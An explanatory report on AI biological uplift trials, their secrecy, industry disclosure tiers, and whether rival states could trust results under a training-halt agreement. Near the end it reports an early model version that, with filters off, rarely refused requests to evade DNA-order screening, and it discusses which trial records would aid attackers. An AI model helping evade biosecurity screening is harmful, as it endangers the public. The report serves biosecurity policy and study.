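# Secret results of AI biological weapons trials and whether rival states can believe them

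## What is a biological uplift trial, and why would a rival state need to believe one?

A biological uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people do biological work, usually work that requires skills a weapons programme would also need. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than other people do with only ordinary tools such as internet search. AI developers and governments run these trials to learn whether a model would let an untrained person do work that once required a specialist. They keep much of what they learn secret because the details could help an attacker. This secrecy would become an international problem if states ever agreed to stop training more capable models once a trial showed dangerous uplift, because a government would then have to give up something valuable based on an experiment run in another country.

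Developers routinely test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and cost less than a trial. Models score high on them. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a benchmark score doesn't show whether a beginner using the same model could keep cells alive in a dish, which can only be tested by having beginners try it in a laboratory.

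### The Active Site trial, step by step

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a biological uplift trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which was the largest public trial of its type at publication.

The team first advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and paid participants by the hour. It enrolled 153 people, most of them undergraduates. Because the participants were novices, the trial doesn't show how much a trained virologist would gain.

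An independent statistician then used an auditable procedure to assign the participants at random, 77 to a group with AI models and 76 to a group without. Random assignment spreads talent and enthusiasm evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences, so if one group does much better than chance would explain, the models are the likely cause.

Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no technical help from staff. Both could search the internet, and the model group could also use the leading models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the other group, firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries above search results.

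How much help people get from a model depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability. Active Site's participants used models without the safety classifiers that screen dangerous requests, and everyone had four hours of general training in using such models before the assignment. That is a moderate effort, and a determined group with months to practise might get more out of the same models.

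Nobody in the trial made anything dangerous. Participants worked on stand-in tasks, which are harmless tasks chosen because they require the same skills as a dangerous one. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which modeled how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic code. The virus was a modified adeno-associated virus that carried the gene for a green fluorescent protein. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

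The last step before the statistics was blind grading. Participants handed in samples under code names, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them, so the graders could not favour either group, even unconsciously. Blinding mattered because the team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work had ended. It did not yet know who had the models; if it had, the change would look like tampering.

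### What Active Site found

Researchers usually compare the two groups with a risk ratio, which is the success rate of the people with the model divided by the success rate of the people without it. The term comes from medicine, and the "risk" here is the chance of success. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often.

Active Site had named completion of the core sequence as its main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, or 5.2%, against five of the 76 without, or 6.6%. The risk ratio is therefore

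(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79.

The models appeared to make people slightly less successful. But nine successes in all is very little evidence, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This means the models might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Far more people succeeded at cell culture, which made the two groups easier to compare. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, and the model group also finished the task about six days sooner.

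Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an approximately 85% probability that the AI helped at all. For the core sequence alone, the same method gives 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had fixed beforehand. Still, the 1.42 estimate is probably the best single number from the trial, and it suggests that the AI helped modestly.

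The trial was also too small for the difficulty of its tasks. When planning it, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. Fewer did, and the researchers later calculated that, at the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and suggests that bad advice from the models caused part of the failure. Many readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. The paper concentrates on one step of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing which fragments to join. In the original analysis, 56 people in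 the model group had chosen correctly and only 12 went on to finish, which suggested that poor manual skill was the obstacle. The notebooks show that many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and a workable method in their final attempt. If those are the people who could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%. The paper adds that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

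*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people do entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of problems, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with internet search alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants, only some of whom were assigned at random. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the contrast with Active Site's trial as a sign that models may help more with digital analysis than with physical work.

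All these figures describe models that hardly anyone still uses. Active Site's participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are several generations behind what is now on sale. Active Site has since done more laboratory work. Its job advert, *Research Protocol Technician*, describes an eight-week project from 24 September to 20 November 2026 in which groups of about 40 beginners would work with or without AI, and it had advertised a similar run for the summer. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, mentions a coming dataset from "a new 2026 novice uplift study", with chat logs and notebook entries. Results do not appear to be public yet, so the most detailed public laboratory evidence is still about the older models.

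### From a trial result to a halt on training

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a much larger, fivefold uplift. An outbreak would not be confined to the country that trained the model, which gives governments a reason to consider acting together.

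One way to do so would be to agree on a halt trigger, a finding that would oblige the states in the agreement to stop training more capable models. No such agreement is in force. States negotiating one would have to define exactly what counts as the finding. The trigger might be a doubling of success on a typical task, for example. The Active Site trial estimated a ratio of 1.42, with an interval reaching 2.62, so it neither demonstrated a doubling nor ruled one out. That result would not have halted training under an agreement that required a demonstrated doubling, but it would have under one that required a halt until a doubling was ruled out. The negotiators would also have to settle who the participants are, which tasks they attempt and how hard the testers work at elicitation, since changing any of these can move the ratio.

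Even with a perfectly worded halt trigger, one state would still have to decide whether to believe a result announced by another. This report calls the state that announces the result the reporting state, and its competitor the rival state. The United States and China are the obvious pair, though either could play either part. If a finding in the reporting state's laboratories set off the trigger, the rival would have to stop training its models too, perhaps while it was catching up, even if the finding was false.

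In ordinary science a sceptic can read the methods, ask for the data and repeat the experiment. Hong and colleagues made much of this possible by publishing their design, pass marks and main results. An advisory board that included national security experts had first weighed the risks and authorised publication. A trial that did find dangerous uplift would be harder to publish safely, since its protocol and transcripts might show an attacker what works. A rival state would then see the conclusion but little of the evidence. Something similar already happens. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, has found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. The article also quotes a finding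 from the institute's internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. A foreign official cannot tell from that sentence how many novices took part, which tasks they did or how often they failed. Nothing at present obliges the official to act on the finding, but a halt trigger would.

### Two claims a rival may have to judge

The rival could be told either "this model gives dangerous uplift" or "our model does not give dangerous uplift", and the two claims call for different evidence.

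A claim that a model provides uplift would set off a halt, and the state making it has to show that people with the model did a task that comparable people without it mostly could not. One well-run trial can establish that. Weak elicitation or unskilled participants would not undermine the result, since stronger efforts would probably have produced even more uplift. The rival will question whether the trial took place as described, whether the graders were fair, and whether the stand-in task resembles anything a weapons-maker would need to do.

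A state makes the second claim when it wants to keep training, or to restart after a halt. It then has to show that something would not happen with any reasonable user and any reasonable effort, which a single trial can rarely show. A government could truthfully describe Active Site's main result, 5.2% against 6.6%, as "no significant difference", but the trial was more likely than not to miss a doubling of the odds, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Elicitation also matters more for this claim. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so a test of novices can understate what a model can do. A state that wanted a reassuring result could get one without falsifying anything, by recruiting too few people, training them badly and leaving the safeguards switched on.

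A developer can make both claims about one model. Anthropic did so in June 2026 in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. The company treats the model as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons, and Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk biology work. It also judged that the model falls below its threshold for help with novel weapons. A rival government might readily accept the first judgement, because admitting it goes against the company's commercial interest, but still want to see the evidence for the second.

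## Why are the records of these trials kept secret?

Besides a risk ratio, the full record of an uplift trial includes the protocol, the tasks, the grading rules, each participant's results, transcripts of conversations with the model, the model's settings and the statistical analysis. It may also include a threat model, the testers' account of who might attack, with what, and by which steps. Developers and governments withhold much of this material, mainly because an attacker could learn from it. They also have other motives, and outsiders can't easily tell which one explains a particular gap.

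### Information hazards and attention hazards

The vocabulary for this fear comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either does harm or helps someone to do it. The paper names these risks but doesn't try to work out how common they are or whether they outweigh the benefits of openness, so it can't settle whether a particular trial record should stay secret.

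Bostrom calls specific dangerous details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details, because a capable group may be able to work them out once it learns that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when publicity points attackers towards an idea or a weakness they would have overlooked, even if the information was already public. Attackers have to search through countless ways to do harm, and defenders who publish a list of their worst vulnerabilities do part of that search for them.

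Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. A developer that labels a deletion with the organism or technique involved tells readers what is worth looking up. A vague label avoids this but leaves honest readers unable to judge whether the deletion was justified.

### What each part of the record could give away

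The parts of a trial record differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker, and in which attackers they would help.

| Part of the record | What publication could do | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Show which routes to an attack experts fear most | People who want to do harm but have no plan |
| Protocol | Very little for a harmless task; for a dangerous one, serve as a work plan | A small group with money and a laboratory |
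| Tasks | Show which skills the testers think matter most | People planning what to learn first |
| Grading rules | Supply correct answers and a way to check one's own work | Novices, who often can't tell whether they have succeeded |
| Transcripts | Supply advice fitted to a beginner's actual mistakes | Novices, and scientists working outside their specialty |
| Individual outcomes | Show where people get stuck and who gets past | Anyone deciding where to spend effort or hire help |
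| Elicitation methods | Teach users to get more out of the model | Anyone with access to a similar model |
| Model weaknesses | Reveal gaps in the safeguards, and subjects on which the model is wrong | Attackers choosing a model and deciding which answers to trust |
| Headline effect | Advertise that the model helps | People who had assumed it was useless for this purpose |

Transcripts are probably the most sensitive part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological tests, gives examples of information hazards, including detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to complete critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. A transcript of a dangerous task could contain all of these, while one of a stand-in task might contain none but could still include useful help with laboratory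 problems.

Novices often get less out of a model than it can give, so publishing elicitation methods could help an attacker considerably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, since users recognise a refusal at once and look elsewhere. A developer that adopted this defence would have to keep those weaknesses secret, because users who knew where the model gave wrong answers would check them against another source.

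The headline result contains no method, but it can still be an attention hazard. Zhang and colleagues use that term for their own paper, which showed novices matching or beating experts on some tests. They published anyway, arguing that concealment would slow the development of safeguards, and gave combined results without operational detail.

Lone amateurs might want these records, and so might state weapons programmes. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which users might have been supporting biological weapons development. The company linked significant research with possible military uses to "state actors of concern".

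### Other motives that look the same

Some deletions protect the testers from legal trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or who publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers use stand-in tasks partly for this reason, and a lawyer might remove a passage that a biologist considers harmless. The report adds that governments often classify relevant data, especially on how states use AI.

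Another motive is to protect trade secrets. Competitors can learn how a model works and what it can do from a record of how testers got the best performance from it. Bostrom counts the loss of such knowledge as a hazard to its owner, although it may not harm the public. This motive is especially strong when the record would go to a rival state, whose own companies may be competing with the developer.

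Testers also hide questions so that they can reuse them. If the questions and answers appear online, developers may include them in the training text for later models, and those models will then score higher without being more capable. People taking the tests can also cheat by looking up the questions. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once testers stop using the questions.

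The remaining motive is embarrassment, which Bostrom lists among his information hazards. A full record might show that a company's safeguards failed, or that the testers ran the trial badly. The company could leave this out and say it did so for security, and outsiders who hadn't read the missing pages would struggle to prove otherwise.

### How much does secrecy protect?

There are two good objections to withholding trial records. Much of the biology is already in textbooks and journals, and the records may contain little that needs hiding if the participants worked only on harmless stand-in tasks. Active Site's trial supports the second objection, since Hong and colleagues were able to publish its design and main results.

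The argument for secrecy is that the record of a trial shows which steps stop people and how a model gets them past those steps. Scientific papers usually omit this. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) describes a celebrated 2010 paper on a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, which devoted two sentences to difficulties with one step. Interviews revealed that the step had failed routinely for two years and that the scientist responsible had considered giving up. *Restricted Science* concludes that fears of terrorists copying experiments from published papers were exaggerated. By the same reasoning, there is more cause to fear the release of trial records, because notebooks and transcripts preserve the failures and the attempts to fix them.

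Even the published part of Active Site's record shows how much such records can reveal. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. The transcripts showed that the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. This is of limited use to an attacker because the tasks were harmless and the models are outdated. The same analysis of a model that succeeded at a dangerous task would be a guide to the difficult parts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) urges researchers to concentrate on how uplift works rather than on statistical significance. That is good scientific advice, but following it would make the records more sensitive.

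Written records can't pass on every skill, however. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye quote a researcher who tried to copy an expert's technique while working beside her with the same materials. He got 20 successful results to her 2,000. If the main obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill, a transcript won't remove it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this obstacle is weaker than people assume. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and argue that models can explain the essentials of such work in words. But their evidence comes from conversations, and most of Active Site's beginners failed to complete the core sequence even with help from newer models.

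Anyone with the model can also ask it the same questions, which limits what secrecy can protect. Secrecy protects most when testers had a version without safeguards and the public can't get one, and much less when the public version's safeguards are weak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Records also become less sensitive with age, because a newer model may give better advice than an old transcript contains.

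On balance, there is a strong case for keeping transcripts, elicitation methods and weaknesses secret when the model is capable and access to it is restricted. There is only a weak case for withholding the number of participants, the method of random assignment and the success rates on harmless tasks.

### The transcripts shown to the New York Times

In April 2026 several scientists who had probed chatbots about biological attacks decided how much of the conversations to reveal, the same choice the owner of a trial record faces. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen of these conversations. They can't show uplift, because that requires a comparison group.

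David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before release, described one conversation in general terms. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics in case they inspired an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Both omissions make his account harder to check, although the second protects a company rather than the public. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some conversations but withheld others as too dangerous. He and other scientists worried that the details could guide attackers, but hoped that publicity would push companies to improve their safeguards.

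Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm, and Google added that its experts had found only public information in the ones involving its model. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Readers can't tell who is right because the newspaper left out the details in dispute.

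### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The closest precedent for withholding part of a biological result is a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports that the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Two teams funded by the US government had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*.

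The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011 the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 31 January 2012 the board explained that it had been unanimous and that it feared full publication would help "some person, organization, or government" make similar viruses for harmful purposes.

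The advice was not binding, and it depended on finding a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those in public health laboratories who might want to watch for the same mutations in nature. The government promised to create a secure system. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the editors of both journals reserved judgement until they learned how genuine researchers would get access.

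The system was never set up. On 16 and 17 February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, who read the full and shortened papers under tight security. They found no practical way to decide who should have access to the details, who would control that access and how distant laboratories would keep the details confidential. They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods weren't new. The group concluded that removing the details was not viable for these papers. Gottron and Shea also describe a diplomatic risk, since countries that supplied flu samples might have stopped if others kept the resulting research from them.

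Export law also made it harder to share the research selectively. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from controls on weapons-related technology, but only while researchers share it openly. Once the two teams agreed to limit access, the exemption lapsed. When the board met again, the foreign experts it consulted could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued special licences, and they had to return their paper copies. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials told the board that it would not be possible to share with only some people. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), another member, Ken Berns, said that no agency had been willing to take on the job.

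The board reversed itself on 29 and 30 March 2012. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also argued that publication would help with tracking the virus and that secrecy could damage international cooperation. The minority concluded that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". The board had also received unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing, so outsiders could not fully check its reasons for changing its mind.

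The US government accepted the advice in April. Fouchier still needed a Dutch export licence, which he had received by 27 April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye criticise the board for interviewing the lead authors and influenza experts but not the people who had done the laboratory work, who knew how hard the experiments would be to copy. They also warn that similar restrictions could lead foreigners to suspect the United States of hiding weapons work. A rival state might likewise suspect that gaps in an uplift trial's record hide weapons work.

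The bird flu precedent is imperfect because flu laboratories around the world had a practical use for the missing details, which created pressure to publish them. Few people outside AI development and biosecurity have a comparable need for transcripts of a model coaching a beginner, so the reporting state would find it easier to keep them secret. But the bird flu system failed even between allies, the United States and the Netherlands. Under a halt trigger, the officials with the strongest reason to ask for the transcripts would work for a rival state.

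## How much do developers and governments publish now?

A government advisory board reviewed the bird flu papers before publication. AI developers largely decide for themselves what to publish about their biological tests, usually in a system card. The leading developers' cards contain many test scores and a judgement about risk, but seldom enough detail for an outsider to check an experiment with human participants.

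### The industry's three tiers

The closest thing to an agreed industry practice is a March 2025 document from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out the members' early thinking on who should see which information about these evaluations.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, type of participant, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
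| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation methods |
| 3 | Only people who need the information to make decisions, such as the developer and national security officials | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private test sets |

The tiers are designed so that information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

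Developers may publish the full method of a test that uses a public benchmark, but the Frontier Model Forum wants the detailed methods of uplift studies shared only within trusted networks or kept private. Active Site disclosed more than the Forum wants when it published its study's design and pass marks.

Many experts wanted developers to disclose their elicitation methods publicly, but there was no consensus, so the methods went into the second tier. The Forum suggests that developers could still publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools. The number of hours alone would be useful to a sceptic, because a model that fails after an afternoon of effort may succeed after a month.

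### Disclosure that depends on the result

The Forum lists 18 categories of information and marks eight as depending on the result. These include the models tested, the sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings, which are most of what the public would otherwise learn from a trial.

Some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because such a result is of little use to an attacker and outsiders need the details to judge the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish as little as an overall risk level.

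Suppose a developer runs the same trial on two models, with 80 beginners each time. The risk ratio is 1.1 in the first trial and 6 in the second. Under the tiers, the developer could publish the first result with its ratio, some sample tasks and an account of the analysis. After the second, it might announce only that the model poses a "high" risk. It could also be vague about the branch of biology and the participants' backgrounds, which the Forum allows when results are sensitive.

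Only the second result could trigger a halt. A rival state would therefore see more of the first result, which would not require it to act, than of the second, which it would most need to check.

The rule still makes sense for the readers the Forum had in mind. A claim that a model can't do something is hard to prove, so it should come with more evidence. The public also loses little by believing an announcement that a model is high-risk. But a rival government that believed the same announcement would have to stop training its own models.

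The rule also weakens secrecy. If developers publish details when the news is good, an unusually thin report suggests that the news is bad, and attackers can infer this as easily as governments can. Cutting the details keeps the method secret, but not the fact that the model helps.

### The STREAM standard

The Forum is concerned with what is safe to release, whereas *STREAM (ChemBio)* starts from what a reader needs to judge a test. Its eight authors, from organisations including METR and Stanford University, consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison with people or another reference point, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a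 point for each it partly meets.

The score measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could run a poor test, describe its faults fully and get a top score, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is safe or that the test was good.

Two of the standard's criteria matter especially for a halt trigger. Developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. They should also describe what evidence would have changed their conclusion. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer announces before testing that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has that skill, and would call for more testing. Announcing the threshold in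 advance prevents the developer from changing it unnoticed after seeing the score.

Developers lose no marks for withholding sensitive details if they give them to an independent body that makes a statement about them.

The criteria apply to benchmarks. For uplift trials there is only an appendix of preliminary advice, based on interviews with people who had run such studies. It covers several ways in which a trial can mislead:

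- **Participants.** A company that recruits its own employees may get people with more technical skill than many attackers. Requiring a security clearance may bring in people with too much specialist knowledge.
- **The comparison group.** People assigned to work without AI can go home and use it there, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the effect. Internet searches now return AI-written material too.
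- **The laboratory.** One person who contaminates a shared work hood can ruin other people's samples.
- **Use of the model.** Participants often use it less than researchers expect. They may not realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment.
- **The task.** Many interviewees doubted that planning exercises on paper tell researchers much about a real attack.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to report how they chose the task, how they recruited people and what they meant by "novice". It also asks for the size of effect the trial could detect, the training participants received, the models and safeguards used, and the steps taken to stop people breaking the rules. Most of this would be harmless to publish. The exception is the task itself, which researchers are asked to describe in as much detail as is "feasible and advisable". The Forum would keep that detail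 within trusted networks, so a developer could follow both sets of advice and still tell the public almost nothing about what the participants did.

### What three reports from 2025 left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models released in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests, and all three then settled the disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

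OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. By the same count, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included sample questions, a full account of elicitation or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusions.

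These gaps can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind's chart showed steady progress from its earlier models to Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't include human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

Someone who read only OpenAI's o3 report might have thought that AI models had stopped improving at virology. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out, so OpenAI isn't entirely to blame.

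Reed and colleagues left out uplift trials because the standard doesn't yet cover them. Their scores are also more than a year old, and they thought reports were becoming more detailed. But benchmarks should be easier to report than uplift trials, since they have no participants to recruit, train or supervise. Developers have therefore probably not documented their uplift trials much better than their benchmarks.

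### Human trials in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic publishes more than most developers about tests with human participants, though the form of the tests in its system cards can vary considerably within a year. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card, gives some of the results. Participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their virology protocols, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

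Counting critical errors is useful because it shows how far participants were from success even when all of them failed. But the same summary reports an average of 5.6 errors for participants using Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than for those using the newer Opus 4.6. Either the newer model was worse at this task, or the groups of participants differed enough to make the comparison unreliable. A rival state would need the individual results to tell which.

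The evidence was quite different by September. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among its methods, but none of the human tests it describes had a group working without the model. One was expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. The specialists mostly used an early version with its harmlessness safeguards removed, developed catastrophic scenarios with it, and rated the uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated its uplift 0.

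"Uplift" here means an expert's opinion of how much the model helped, not a measured difference between two groups. Such opinions are useful, especially from people who know what a real attack would require, but the chemists' ratings show how much experts can disagree about the same model.

Anthropic also reports a 16-hour exercise with five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models. Their stand-in task was to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

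All five teams had the model, so the exercise tested whether generalists with AI could do as well as specialists with AI. Five teams are too few to settle that. The only evidence about working without the model is that seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible.

Anthropic used more people for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model, and 14 said so in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

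These are larger numbers of people, but the headline effect is still an estimate, because participants guessed what they could have done without the model and graders guessed how long the work would have taken. A second group of 16 without the model could have replaced both guesses with a measurement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but asks how high the number would have had to be to cross it. Reed and colleagues could not find this information in any of the 2025 reports.

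Anthropic's benchmark reporting is clearer on this point. In the September card, Anthropic calls a score of 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks and reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It concludes that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and treats the model as if it can.

This caution explains some of the gaps in the published record. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 takes the same approach and treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones.

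A company can reasonably assume the danger without proving it, because adding safeguards is easier than proving they are necessary. But a halt trigger couldn't work this way. A rival would want to see an experiment that demonstrated the danger, and a developer that had assumed the danger might never have run one.

The thresholds can also change. The redacted public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing judgements from different months therefore needs to check that they use the same definition.

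OpenAI's recent publications contain a lot of new evidence about what models can do by themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the tests in the company's November card. The first tests whether the model can predict if experiments will support particular hypotheses, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. In the second, the model invents methods for computational biology, and in the third it runs a simulated laboratory and alters the DNA of three harmless organisms. Like benchmarks, these tests can't show what a beginner could do with the model's help.

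SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds an outside view of the same release. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public launch, and has since published a technical report with its methods, benchmark results and limitations. It also disclosed an embarrassing weakness in an early version of the model, which, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI had already supplied a version that refused every such request. The Forum's tiers should work in the same way, with testers reporting a weakness privately, the developer fixing it, and the public hearing about it afterwards.

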